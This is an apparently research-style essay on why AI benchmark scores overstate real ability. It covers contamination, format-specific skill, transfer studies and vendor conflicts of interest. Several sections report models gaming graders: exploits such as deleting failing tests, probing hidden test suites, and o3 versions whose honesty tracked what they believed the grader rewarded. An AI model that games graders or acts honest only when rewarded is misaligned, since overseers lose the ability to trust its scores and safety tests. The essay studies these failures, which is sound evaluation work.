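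Code provides evidence in the other direction. Customers have always wanted code that is easy to maintain, but in Alex Shaw's experience, agents kept writing needlessly complicated programs even as scores on Terminal-Bench rose to around 80%. A laboratory that followed only its customers' wishes would have worked harder to fix this. But a researcher told Barber and Denain that good design is hard to score. That difficulty would limit a laboratory's training even if it ignored public benchmarks.

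The most plausible account is that customers largely determine which fields laboratories invest in, while the available graders affect which parts of the work models practise. A benchmark can turn a broad aim such as "better at office work" into a list of tasks that a laboratory can order. Testing this account properly would require laboratories' purchase records from before and after a benchmark came out. Even the vendors often don't know how their products are used. A founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say whether buyers used them for reinforcement learning or to produce examples for imitation.

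NVIDIA has been the most direct of the laboratories about how benchmarks influence its choice of data. Its report on Nemotron 3 Ultra states that it chose AfterQuery's tasks for their similarity to GDPval. The Qwen team removed training tasks that overlapped with the benchmarks it planned to report, so it had at least some of those benchmarks in mind when it prepared the data. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. OpenAI and Anthropic both sent XLANG Lab corrections to OSWorld, so they had studied individual tasks closely enough to find mistakes.

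## What a higher score shows after training aimed at the test

NVIDIA chose AfterQuery's tasks because they resembled GDPval. When a laboratory picks training tasks this way, its model will probably score higher on the benchmark, but the score becomes a poorer guide to how well the model does office work. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

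The law doesn't specify how much of a gain is real. In some recent experiments, more than half of the gain also appeared on a different test, and in others almost none did.

### Four sources of a higher score

| Source of the gain | What has changed in the model | Where the gain would shrink |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General improvement | It does the work better | Nowhere that calls for the same ability |
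| Same-form skill | It has habits that suit tasks in this format | On the same work in another format |
| Contamination | It has seen the benchmark's own questions or answers | On newly written questions |
| Reward hacking | It gets points from the grader without doing the task | Under a grader that catches the trick |

People who read a benchmark score usually want to know about general improvement, but a single training run can produce all four.

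Data vendors can easily sell same-form skill without meaning to. Suppose a benchmark tests whether a model can process expense claims. Every task comes with a policy document and a folder of receipts, and the grader looks for a total in a spreadsheet. A vendor that has seen only a few published samples copies their format and writes 2,000 new claims. A model trained on these learns to read the policy first, to expect exactly one receipt that breaks the rules, and to put the total in the last row.

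Those habits also raise its score on the benchmark's secret tasks, but they help much less at a company where claims arrive by email and half the receipts are missing. No answer has leaked, so searching the training data for copied questions would find nothing.

Keeping test sets private therefore gives little protection against this kind of training. The EvalEval Coalition (2026) examined 60 benchmarks that major developers use in their technical reports and found high or very high saturation in 29. It lists private test sets among the measures that don't prevent saturation once developers know what the tasks are like. Real progress also saturates benchmarks, so the count doesn't show how many of the gains weren't real.

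### Estimating how much carries over

One way to estimate transfer is to compare the gain on the target benchmark with the gain on a new test of the same ability, one that nobody could have trained for. With invented numbers:

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target benchmark | 45% | 80% | 35 points |
| New test | 40% | 55% | 15 points |

Here 15 of the 35 points, or 43%, carried over. The other 20 came from some mixture of same-form skill, contamination and reward hacking.

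A simpler method needs only the finished model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends subtracting the model's score on a matched set of unreleased tasks from its public score, which gives 25 points in this example. But the model already scored 5 points lower on the new test before training, presumably because the new test is a little harder, so training added only 20 points to the gap. Comparing gains removes a constant difference in difficulty, though it requires a result from before the training. Outsiders often have to substitute a result from the developer's previous model.

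A third test can help divide the missing 20 points by cause. Suppose the laboratory has fresh questions in the target's format, and the model's score on those rose from 45% to 72%, a gain of 27 points. Then about 8 points came from having seen particular questions, and about 12 from habits that suit only the format. This still doesn't isolate reward hacking, because a trick that works on one grader will often work on another of the same design. Detecting it requires inspecting the successful attempts or grading them differently.

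The estimate also assumes that a one-point gain reflects the same improvement on both tests. This is often false, because scores can change little despite progress when nearly all of a test's tasks are too hard or too easy. A common way to put tests on the same scale is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 45% to 80% multiplies the odds by about 4.9. The table applies the same multiplier to other starting scores.

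| Starting score | Score after the same improvement | Gain | Apparent share of the 35 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 80% | 35 points | 100% |
| 40% | 77% | 37 points | 104% |
| 10% | 35% | 25 points | 72% |
| 2% | 9% | 7 points | 20% |
| 90% | 98% | 8 points | 22% |

A tester who used a very hard new test could conclude that only 20% of the gain had carried over when all of it had. In the worked example, the choice of measure matters little because the starting scores on both tests are near the middle of the range. The share that carried over is 38% when measured in log-odds, instead of 43%.

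Chance matters more, because if the new test has 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points and the gain has one of about 7. The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 points, or 4% to 82% of the 35 points. With 1,000 tasks, the range narrows to about 30% to 55%. For the comparison to be fair, the harness and computing budget must also stay the same, and vendors must not have sold tasks that resemble the new test.

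### GSM1k, a private copy of a public test

The best-known experiment of this kind dates from 2024, when top models scored over 95% on GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) at the data vendor Scale AI commissioned a private copy, called GSM1k, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

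People wrote 2,108 problems without help from a language model. A second group solved each one independently, and the team dropped any problem where the two answers differed. Models find big numbers harder, so after a final audit the team discarded more problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8k's, which left 1,205 problems.

The team then checked that the two tests matched:

- People who saw four GSM8k problems and one from GSM1k picked out the newcomer 21.83% of the time. Guessing would give 20%.
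- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8k.
- Two older models, whose training data predated GSM8k, scored about the same on both.

Scores fell by as much as 8% on the copy. Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower on it, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or no drop. Some lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also dropped sharply, which Zhang and colleagues considered evidence of Goodhart's law.

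Memorization explains part of the gap. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to drop further, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). A model with a contaminated score can still have considerable real ability. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model over 25 times its size.

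GSM1k matches the original test, GSM8K, in form and difficulty, so it is good at detecting contamination but poor at detecting skill that is limited to problems of that form. A model that had practised on thousands of similar sums would do equally well on both tests. The leading models' good results therefore don't show that their arithmetic carried over to other work, such as a set of company accounts.

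### Matching the tests in advance

Some later benchmarks include the comparison from the start. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has a public set of questions and a held-out one. Before release, 13 models' scores on the two sets differed by 0.05 points on average and never by more than 0.16. If a future model scores several points higher on the public questions than on the held-out ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

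Public and held-out questions from the same benchmark can differ in difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 held-out ones. Its 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public questions. A model with that gap could train on the public questions, gain 3.8 points on them, and score the same on both sets, which would hide the training. A comparison with the held-out problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, on which OpenAI's models did better, has the same weakness.

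Models can score much higher on a public benchmark than on a carefully matched twin. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a 2024 experiment that required twins of a public question-answering benchmark to pass four statistical checks before use. Some of the 20 models still scored as much as 16 points higher on the public version.

### Rewritten tasks and remembered rules

In 2026 researchers began to modify existing agent tasks instead of writing new ones. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, takes 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE, changes the requirements or the starting code, and updates the tests to match. Some of the changes are small, such as requiring lowercase filenames. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote its tasks from scratch, so models can't have learned the fixes from the projects' histories the way they did with SWE-bench.

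*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two recent Chinese models in the same harness:

| Model | Original tasks | Rewritten tasks | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Both models kept over 80% of their original scores. Part of the drop may reflect harder tasks, since an extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong. Testing a model that had never trained on anything like DeepSWE would show how much harder the tasks are, as testing older models did for GSM1k, but few strong coding models of 2026 could be used for this.

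The researchers also found signs of contamination, which they call "benchleaking", in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that leads Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67.2%. One task is to write a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. The task description doesn't mention vocal ranges, but the hidden tests check for them. When the researchers got the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the tests use.

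One example proves little, since a musician could guess standard ranges, but the comparison with the previous model is stronger evidence. When the models solved the tasks normally, K3.1 Pro's output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3. When the researchers prompted each model's reasoning to list its instructions, the counts were 34 of 66 and 6 of 66. An earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker found that K3.1 kept applying such a rule even after they edited the task to contradict it.

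A judging model produced the counts from one attempt per task, so some of the matches may be lucky guesses. The counts still cast doubt on the 67.2%, but they don't show how many of those passes depended on a remembered rule.

Test questions can also leak into pre-training data. The researchers gave five solved examples and a test question to four base models, which had been pre-trained but not trained further as assistants, and let them keep writing past the answer. Some reproduced the benchmark's next questions in order, with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base copied a typo, "examble", from HumanEval. The researchers counted a task as leaked only if the complete question and reference answer appeared together. They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks with every leaked task marked wrong.

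| Base model | Share of HumanEval leaked | Average score | Average with leaked tasks marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2% | 68.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0% | 76.5% |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It had also memorised 80.1% of GSM8k's test problems. The adjusted average understates ability, because a model might have solved many of the leaked tasks anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for instance, falls from 100% to 3.66%, but a modern model can write more than 4% of those short programs unaided. The strict matching, however, undercounts memorisation, because it misses questions that a model remembers in different words.

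### Checking the grader

New questions don't reveal reward hacking if the same weak grader marks them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) changes the grading instead. A coding agent gets a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests then use the features in combination, as a customer would. An agent that wrote code only to satisfy the visible tests should do much worse on the hidden ones. An honest agent that has trouble making features work together should too, so someone still has to read the code to tell the two apart.

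*ImpossibleBench* avoids this ambiguity by giving models tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. No honest solution can pass, so every pass comes from an exploit, such as deleting the failing test. The result measures how readily a model cheats, but it doesn't show how many points to subtract from the model's score on another benchmark.

Models also target hidden tests. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR detected more cheating by that model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

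### Transfer from one environment to another

Rewritten tests stay close to the original. Studies of RL environments examine transfer to tasks that differ more from those used in training, which matters to a laboratory that buys a few simulated workplaces and hopes for an agent that can work in any office.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small Qwen models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five. For the model with 7 billion parameters:

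| Training environment | Gain there | Average gain in the other four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.9 points | 4.8 points |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | 14.9 points | 5.9 points |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 47.3 points | 6.7 points |
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | 65.4 points | 3.1 points |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 21.8 points | −3.2 points |

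On average the model gained 41.5 points where it trained and 3.4 elsewhere, so 8% of the gain carried over. That isn't directly comparable with the 43% in the invented example, because shopping and household chores require different abilities and nobody should expect full transfer between them.

Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, more than it raised the SearchQA score. WebShop improved because the model had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search bar. Training on BabyAI lowered the WebShop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the model had come to rely on the list. This same-form skill did harm once the format changed.

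Training transferred well within one environment. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. A vendor that tests its product on held-out tasks from the same environment will therefore tend to report a large gain, which is weak evidence of improvement on the buyer's other uses.

Two other studies also found weak transfer from ordinary reinforcement learning. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that it often lowered success in unfamiliar domains. In *SEAL* (2026), ordinary training on one tool-use benchmark raised the average score on held-out tool-use benchmarks by only about one point. A method that targeted general mistakes, such as changing a record without checking it first, gained 2.2 to 4.3 times as much, though these ratios are rough because the study ran each condition once.

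The best result comes from a vendor. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), all at Surge AI, simulated the customer support desk of a computer parts shop, with over 2,500 records and 23 tools. They trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, for one pass through 1,000 tasks, using expert-written rubrics.

| Test | Before | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
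| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.4% | 36.8% | 11.4 points |
| τ²-bench, shop customers | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 points |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 points |
| BFCL, several tool calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 points |
| BFCL, single tool calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 points |

By the simple estimate, 60% of the gain carried over to Toolathlon. Toolathlon is a demanding comparison because its 108 tasks include running computer clusters and marking students' work, which have little to do with selling computer parts. The model also became more reliable, solving 17.6% of the tasks on all three runs, up from 9.3%. Training halved the number of errors on parallel tool calls, though the score rose only slightly because it was already high.

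Mehta and colleagues credit the gains to the realism and variety of their tasks, but they didn't train a second copy on a cheaper or simpler environment, so the experiment doesn't show which feature helped. Surge AI also chose which outside benchmarks to report. Their model's much larger size may explain some of the contrast with Xi and colleagues, whose smallest model had 3 billion parameters. The trained GLM 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on Corecraft's held-out tasks, but on Toolathlon it placed between Grok 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, so a buyer who saw only the Corecraft ranking would expect too much of the trained model.

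### When a model learns what graders want

Training against graders can also change what a model aims for. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, define reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developer wants behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed:

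1. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.
2. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, about what the grader and OpenAI's leadership want. In one set the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set the preferences are reversed.
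3. They trained one copy of each version on each set.
4. They gave every copy coding tasks that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise, and counted the broken promises.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed would earn reward. The researchers used documents because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

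The researchers ran the same procedure with harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions again followed the grader more, on average, across 14 coding evaluations. Behaviour changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply more suggestible. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

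The findings cover coding tasks, and the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. The versions of o3 studied also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. That training might reduce the tendency, or it might only teach the model what safety graders reward.

A released model has shown signs of the same habit. LatchBio, a biology software company, read attempts by Kimi K3 at the company's tests. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model kept referring to a "grader", even where none existed, and spent much of its reasoning on what the test's author had intended.

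Reward-seeking makes the transfer estimate less reliable, because guessing what a grader wants helps a model on any graded test, including a new one. The resulting gain would carry over to other benchmarks but not to work that nobody grades.

Training in many different environments is the obvious remedy for narrow skills, but it may encourage reward-seeking. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and enough variety can make it dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

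For example, suppose a laboratory divides 100,000 attempts evenly among 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can succeed in at most 10,000 attempts. With 1,000 environments, that limit falls to 100. In either case, working out what the grader rewards can help in all 100,000.

Training on varied environments favours both honest problem-solving and reward-seeking. It separates the two only where a grader rewards something its developer didn't intend, and there it favours reward-seeking. A laboratory that buys a thousand varied environments with poorly designed graders could therefore get an agent that does well on every test because it seeks reward. This remains a hypothesis, and the o3 study didn't vary the number of environments.

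### Release decisions and forecasts

A laboratory that believes an inflated score may release an agent for work it can't do, or supervise it too little. Inflated scores can also make forecasts too optimistic. If the gains in the invented example took a year, someone who extrapolated from the target test's 35-point gain would expect the new test's score to rise from 55% to 90% in one more year. At the new test's own pace of 15 points a year, that rise would take more than two years.

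Inflated scores are most dangerous in tests of safety. A reward-seeking model may score well on a test of honesty because it believes the grader rewards honesty, as the late version of o3 did. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a score can't distinguish a model that will stay honest without oversight from one that won't. Training the model against its failures may only make it better at predicting what the grader rewards.

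A score can also be too low. OpenAI paid to have SWE-bench checked partly because unfair tasks could hide a dangerous ability. Testing one model with one attempt per task has a similar effect. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared 21 models on 16 benchmarks and argue that single-model scores systematically understate what users can get by combining several models and keeping the best of many attempts. Their upper limit on performance assumes a judge that always picks the right answer. An office worker rarely has such a judge, but an attacker often does, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails.

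Correcting for inflated scores can create the same danger. If a model scores 80% on a public hacking benchmark and 55% on a new one, the lower score better predicts how it will perform against unfamiliar targets. But what the model learned to gain the other 25 points still works on real networks that resemble the exercises, and a model that remembers a published exploit can use it on any computer whose owner hasn't patched the flaw.

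## Conflicts of interest and ways to keep tests independent

A company that tests AI models has a full conflict of interest when it decides what counts as success, knows the answers, and earns money when its customers' models improve. None of these conditions is a problem alone. University researchers who write a test meet the first two, and a company that sells practice tasks for somebody else's test meets only the third. Halluminate meets all three because it wrote a finance benchmark and sells training environments for the same kind of work.

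A benchmark maker that also sells training data has a reason to test skills that its data teaches, or to tell a paying customer how a grader works. This conflict of interest isn't evidence of cheating, but outsiders usually can't tell from a score whether the maker has done either.

### What a benchmark maker can sell

| Source of the conflict | Closest documented case | What no public evidence shows |
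| --- | --- | --- |
| The test's own items | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath problems and holds most of the solutions | That OpenAI trained on them |
| Similar items | Snorkel AI sells tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench | How much the buyers' models improved at real work |
| Early access | Developers see private scores and conversations from Arena before a release | That paying Arena buys a better rank |
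| Shares or funding | Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have invested in Halluminate, AfterQuery and Bespoke Labs | That an investor changed a result |

Selling the test's own items would do the most damage, since a customer could train on the answers. No vendor in these cases sold a laboratory the secret answers to a live benchmark for training.

Selling training items that resemble those in a test is common and harder to judge, because good teaching also uses practice that resembles the exam. Surge AI sells training data, and it trained a model in a simulated company that it also uses as a test. The paper about this work has appeared under two titles, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* and *EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026). Training on similar items can raise a score substantially even when no test items leak. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), researchers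 removed training tasks that overlapped with the test and still raised a model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 27.4%.

AI laboratories and investors both help fund benchmarks. OpenAI paid for the checking of SWE-bench Verified, and laboratories help pay for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard. The venture capital firm a16z, which co-led Arena's first large funding round, has also given grants to SWE-bench and the ARC Prize, as its *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* explains. Shares and grants create different pressures, because a shareholder gains whenever the company sells more, while a researcher with a grant may only hope for another one.

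### Snorkel AI's grants

Snorkel AI combines several of these roles. It came out of Stanford's AI laboratory in 2019 and sells datasets and environments. Its chief executive, Alex Ratner, told the podcast Chain of Thought in April 2026 that the company works with nearly all the major AI laboratories. He said most of its data is valuable only if it exposes gaps in what models can do, and "sometimes that's the only thing we get paid for."

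Snorkel AI's *Closing the Evaluation Gap in Agentic AI* (2026) announced the Open Benchmarks Grants in February, with a $3 million commitment. On 7 October the company increased the commitment to $30 million, about 9% of the $350 million it had raised from investors two weeks earlier at a valuation of $3.5 billion.

Grant recipients don't get cash, although the February announcement promised "funding". Under Snorkel AI's *Terms & conditions*, as they stood in July, a grant consists of expert-made data, time from Snorkel's researchers and engineers, and computing credits from partner companies. Any dollar figure is an estimate of what those services are worth. The programme's current page, Snorkel AI's *$30M for the next wave of open benchmarks*, lists the same kinds of help. This arrangement involves the vendor's own staff in making the test, whereas a team given cash could hire experts from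 another firm.

Snorkel AI named the first six supported projects in July. Three are familiar: Terminal-Bench 2.1, Terminal-Bench 3.0 and OSWorld 2.0. The others are:

- Agents' Last Exam, from the University of California, Berkeley, which tests professional work in 55 fields. More than 300 industry experts had supplied over 1,500 tasks, towards a target of 5,000.
- Continual Learning Bench, from Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which tests whether an agent gets better over a series of related tasks.
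- SlopCode Bench, from Wisconsin–Madison, which tracks how code gets worse as an agent keeps extending its own work.

By October Snorkel counted more than 25 benchmarks, finished or in development, at a dozen institutions. It hasn't published the size of each grant. If the original $3 million covered all of them, the average would be about $120,000 in services.

Recipients formally keep a good deal of independence. They own the data, tools and papers they produce, and the terms give Snorkel no right to approve results or delay publication. Researchers on Snorkel's fellowship choose their own questions and keep their university posts. In return, recipients must acknowledge Snorkel's support and release what they make under an open licence. Snorkel can end a team's participation at any time.

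Read literally, the open licence rules out a held-out set made with the grant, because the team has to publish all the data it produces. The terms also make non-public information shared during a project confidential, but they don't stop Snorkel from selling tasks that resemble the benchmark it supports.

Snorkel AI sells Terminal-Bench+, a set of thousands of "T-Bench 2.0-style tasks" for reinforcement learning and testing, with new batches every quarter. It describes its roles in Terminal-Bench itself as task author, data partner and supporter through the grants. Its SWE-Bench-CLI+ and GDPval+ products are named after two more benchmarks that other people made.

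Snorkel AI has also measured how training on GDPval+ affects a model's score on OpenAI's original GDPval. In November 2026 it reported training a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,105 GDPval+ tasks, with about 102,000 attempts, or 92 per task. The model's score on GDPval's 220-task public set rose from 31.9% to 40.7%, a gain of about 19 tasks.

### Who sits on the committee

The grants have a steering committee of six. The programme's page identifies Chris Ré of Stanford as a co-founder of Snorkel, but it lists Fred Sala only as an assistant professor at Wisconsin–Madison, as did the July press release. Ratner, however, told Chain of Thought that SlopCode Bench came from the Wisconsin laboratory of Snorkel's chief scientist, whom he called Fred. Snorkel AI's *Vincent Sunn Chen* also lists Sala among the company's contributors to OSWorld 2.0. Sala also co-wrote Continual Learning Bench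 with Chen, who runs the grants.

A third member, Ludwig Schmidt of Stanford, co-wrote *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on a benchmark that has received support more than once. The programme's page and terms contain no information on who makes the final decisions or whether members step aside when their own work is considered.

Nothing suggests that any of these people pushed through a weak project. Experts on benchmarks are scarce, and a committee without any ties to the field would probably choose badly. The ties are public, but a reader has to piece them together from a podcast, a press release and several lists of authors. Snorkel could fix that by listing every member's company role, and it could also publish a rule on when members should step aside.

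### The case for letting vendors in

Vendors have money and experts that universities lack. Few academic groups could pay for screening on the scale of Harbor-Index or recruit 300 professionals to write tasks. The experts may matter more than the money. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), the study behind the EvalEval Coalition's count of saturated tests, found that benchmarks curated by experts stayed unsaturated longer. This is only a correlation, and expert-made tests may also be harder for other reasons.

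Vendors also know where current models fail, because laboratories pay them to find out. Some of the work they support corrects faults in earlier tests. Ré, for example, co-wrote the audit by Buchanan and colleagues that led to Terminal-Bench 2.1. SlopCode Bench measures the weakness that Alex Shaw noticed in coding agents and that Terminal-Bench did not detect.

Making benchmarks and writing training tasks also take overlapping skills. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees guessed that the best writers of training tasks are the people whose benchmarks others use. If that is right, a strict ban on doing both would make either the tests or the training worse.

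Academics have incentives too. In UC Santa Barbara's *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, a research group celebrates two rival laboratories using its benchmarks on the same day and calls adoption "a strong form of validation". A researcher who wants such recognition has a reason to make tests that laboratories like.

The main objection to the grants is that they give Snorkel influence over what the field measures. Snorkel prefers benchmarks with complex environments, long tasks and outputs that are hard to grade. Models probably do need better tests in these areas, but these are also the areas where laboratories most need to buy expert-made data. In September, the launch posts for models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 cited benchmarks that the grants support. Snorkel can therefore help create a benchmark, see early how models fail on it, and sell training data for it. Grant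 recipients may also hesitate to publish evidence that training on purchased data improves little beyond the test score, though there is no sign that anyone has withheld such a result.

On balance, the grants seem better than no funding, since rivals can inspect and use all the resulting work. A vendor's help is least risky when it improves the test for everyone, such as by finding a broken grader. It is riskier when the vendor chooses the skill to be measured or sees the answers months before its competitors, because outsiders can't correct for that advantage. Terminal-Bench-Science roughly follows this division by leaving the standard for tasks to scientists.

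### Six remedies compared

| Remedy | Who uses it now | What it helps against | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosing funding and access | The Arena study's authors, Terminal-Bench | Hidden interests | Readers can't correct the score |
| Held-out sets | Epoch AI, Scale AI | Leaked or sold answers | The holder may have a stake |
| Replacing tasks | Terminal-Bench | Memorised answers | Vendors renew training tasks too |
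| Separating measurement from sales | No clear example among the vendors here | Inside knowledge reaching customers | Both teams have the same owner |
| Non-profit or government testing | METR, UK AI Security Institute | Interest in selling data | Testers depend on others for money and access |
| Tests the developer didn't choose | Center for AI Safety, Artificial Analysis | Selective reporting | Developers can prepare for well-known tests |

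### Disclosure and the rules that require it

Disclosure helps readers judge how sceptical to be of a result, but rarely lets them work out how much to adjust it. Snorkel AI reported that Grok 4.5 passed 29% of about 2,000 tasks on GDPval+, against 22% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for Claude Opus 4.8. It disclosed that Grok had run in its developer's own harness, at the developer's request, while the other two models had run in a different one. Readers therefore know that the harness may account for some of Grok's seven-point lead over GPT-5.5, but not how much.

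A disclosure should also cover whether the sponsor saw the questions, the solutions or other companies' results. Readers can't learn this from a sentence that only thanks the sponsor.

Official guidance has started to recommend disclosure. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators at least signal any potential conflicts of interest in how they produce and report results, though there is no penalty for ignoring the proposal. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, describes outside evaluators as crucial to trust in AI.

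NeurIPS is the most relevant conference here because it has a benchmark track and has accepted two of the grant-supported benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam and Continual Learning Bench. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors in that track to explain what claims their evaluation supports and under what assumptions. Authors who submit datasets must also supply standardised information on how they made the data and what its limitations are. The conference's general policies also apply to the track, and in recent years its paper templates have included instructions to declare funding and competing interests.

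That duty applies to papers, so it doesn't cover a vendor that launches a benchmark on its own website, as Halluminate did. No conference or government appears to have a binding rule that specifically requires benchmark makers to declare that they sell training data for the skill they measure.

### Who holds the answers

A held-out set protects a benchmark only to the extent that its holder can be trusted not to misuse it. Scale AI holds the private part of SWE-bench Pro and also sells training data, so it has access to the answers and would profit from misusing them. Epoch AI, which developed FrontierMath, sells no environments, but OpenAI owns most of the benchmark's problems. The best holder would be an organisation with no data business and no funding from AI laboratories, but few such organisations exist.

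Secrecy also hides mistakes. One solution is to let a second organisation inspect the held-out questions under a confidentiality agreement. Even then, the questions don't stay entirely secret, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers, and the developer may keep a copy unless a contract forbids it.

Governments face the same choice between openness and secrecy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises the Canadian proposal as a case for maximum transparency, except for sensitive material such as tests of hacking or weapons knowledge. Publishing these tests could help attackers and contaminate the training data of future models.

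Replacing tasks reduces the need to keep old ones secret. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* argues that stale tests are "not neutral" because they give people bad information.

Replacing a test's tasks works well against memorised answers but poorly against skill specific to the test's format, because a laboratory can buy new practice tasks in that format every quarter. Snorkel, for example, builds its SWE-bench-style tasks from recently merged code changes so that they stay useful for the next generation of models. A vendor that contributes replacement tasks also knows part of the next test before its competitors do.

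### Separate teams and outside testers

A vendor could separate the staff who write its benchmarks from the staff who sell data, as banks do with the analysts who rate companies' shares. The two groups would not share access to unreleased tasks, and the benchmark writers would receive no sales bonuses. In its job advertisement *Research Scientist*, Snorkel AI instead seeks one person to design datasets for training and evaluation and to turn benchmark results into "compelling narratives" about the value of expert-made data for customers.

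Separation weakens a vendor's benchmarks, because their quality depends on the vendor's knowledge of failures. It is also hard to verify from outside, and an informal conversation between employees can undo it. Buyers can protect themselves more simply by getting their tests and training data from different companies. Laboratories could do this easily, since Cai reports that they each work with 20 to 30 vendors.

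Non-profit and government testers don't sell training data, but they still need funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are so small that they could become dependent on the companies they assess. The history of FrontierMath and Mechanize shows that non-profit status alone does little to guarantee independence.

Philanthropy can replace some of this money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, invited proposals for harder tests of abilities relevant to catastrophic risks. Governments also concentrate on dangerous abilities. France's institute has published advice on what evaluators should prioritise when time, computing power and expertise are limited. Neither kind of funder has an obvious reason to pay for tests of how models handle expense claims or company acquisitions, so vendors will probably keep funding those.

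The remaining remedy is for an outside tester, rather than the developer, to choose the tests and run every model on the same set. Baack and colleagues found little overlap between the tests that developers advertise, which leaves each developer free to pick tests on which its own models score well. Developers soon learn which tests an outsider uses, though, so the tester should ideally choose them after a model is released.

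Random selection works only with a large pool of tests. Suppose a laboratory has prepared for 50 benchmarks, about as many as Lambert says laboratories prioritise, and a tester draws ten at random from a pool that includes all 50. If the pool has 54 benchmarks, as many as Harbor has converted, the laboratory will have prepared for about nine of the ten. If the pool has 500, the laboratory will have prepared for about one. Vendor-funded benchmarks could help fill such a pool, as long as the vendors don't choose which tests the tester draws.
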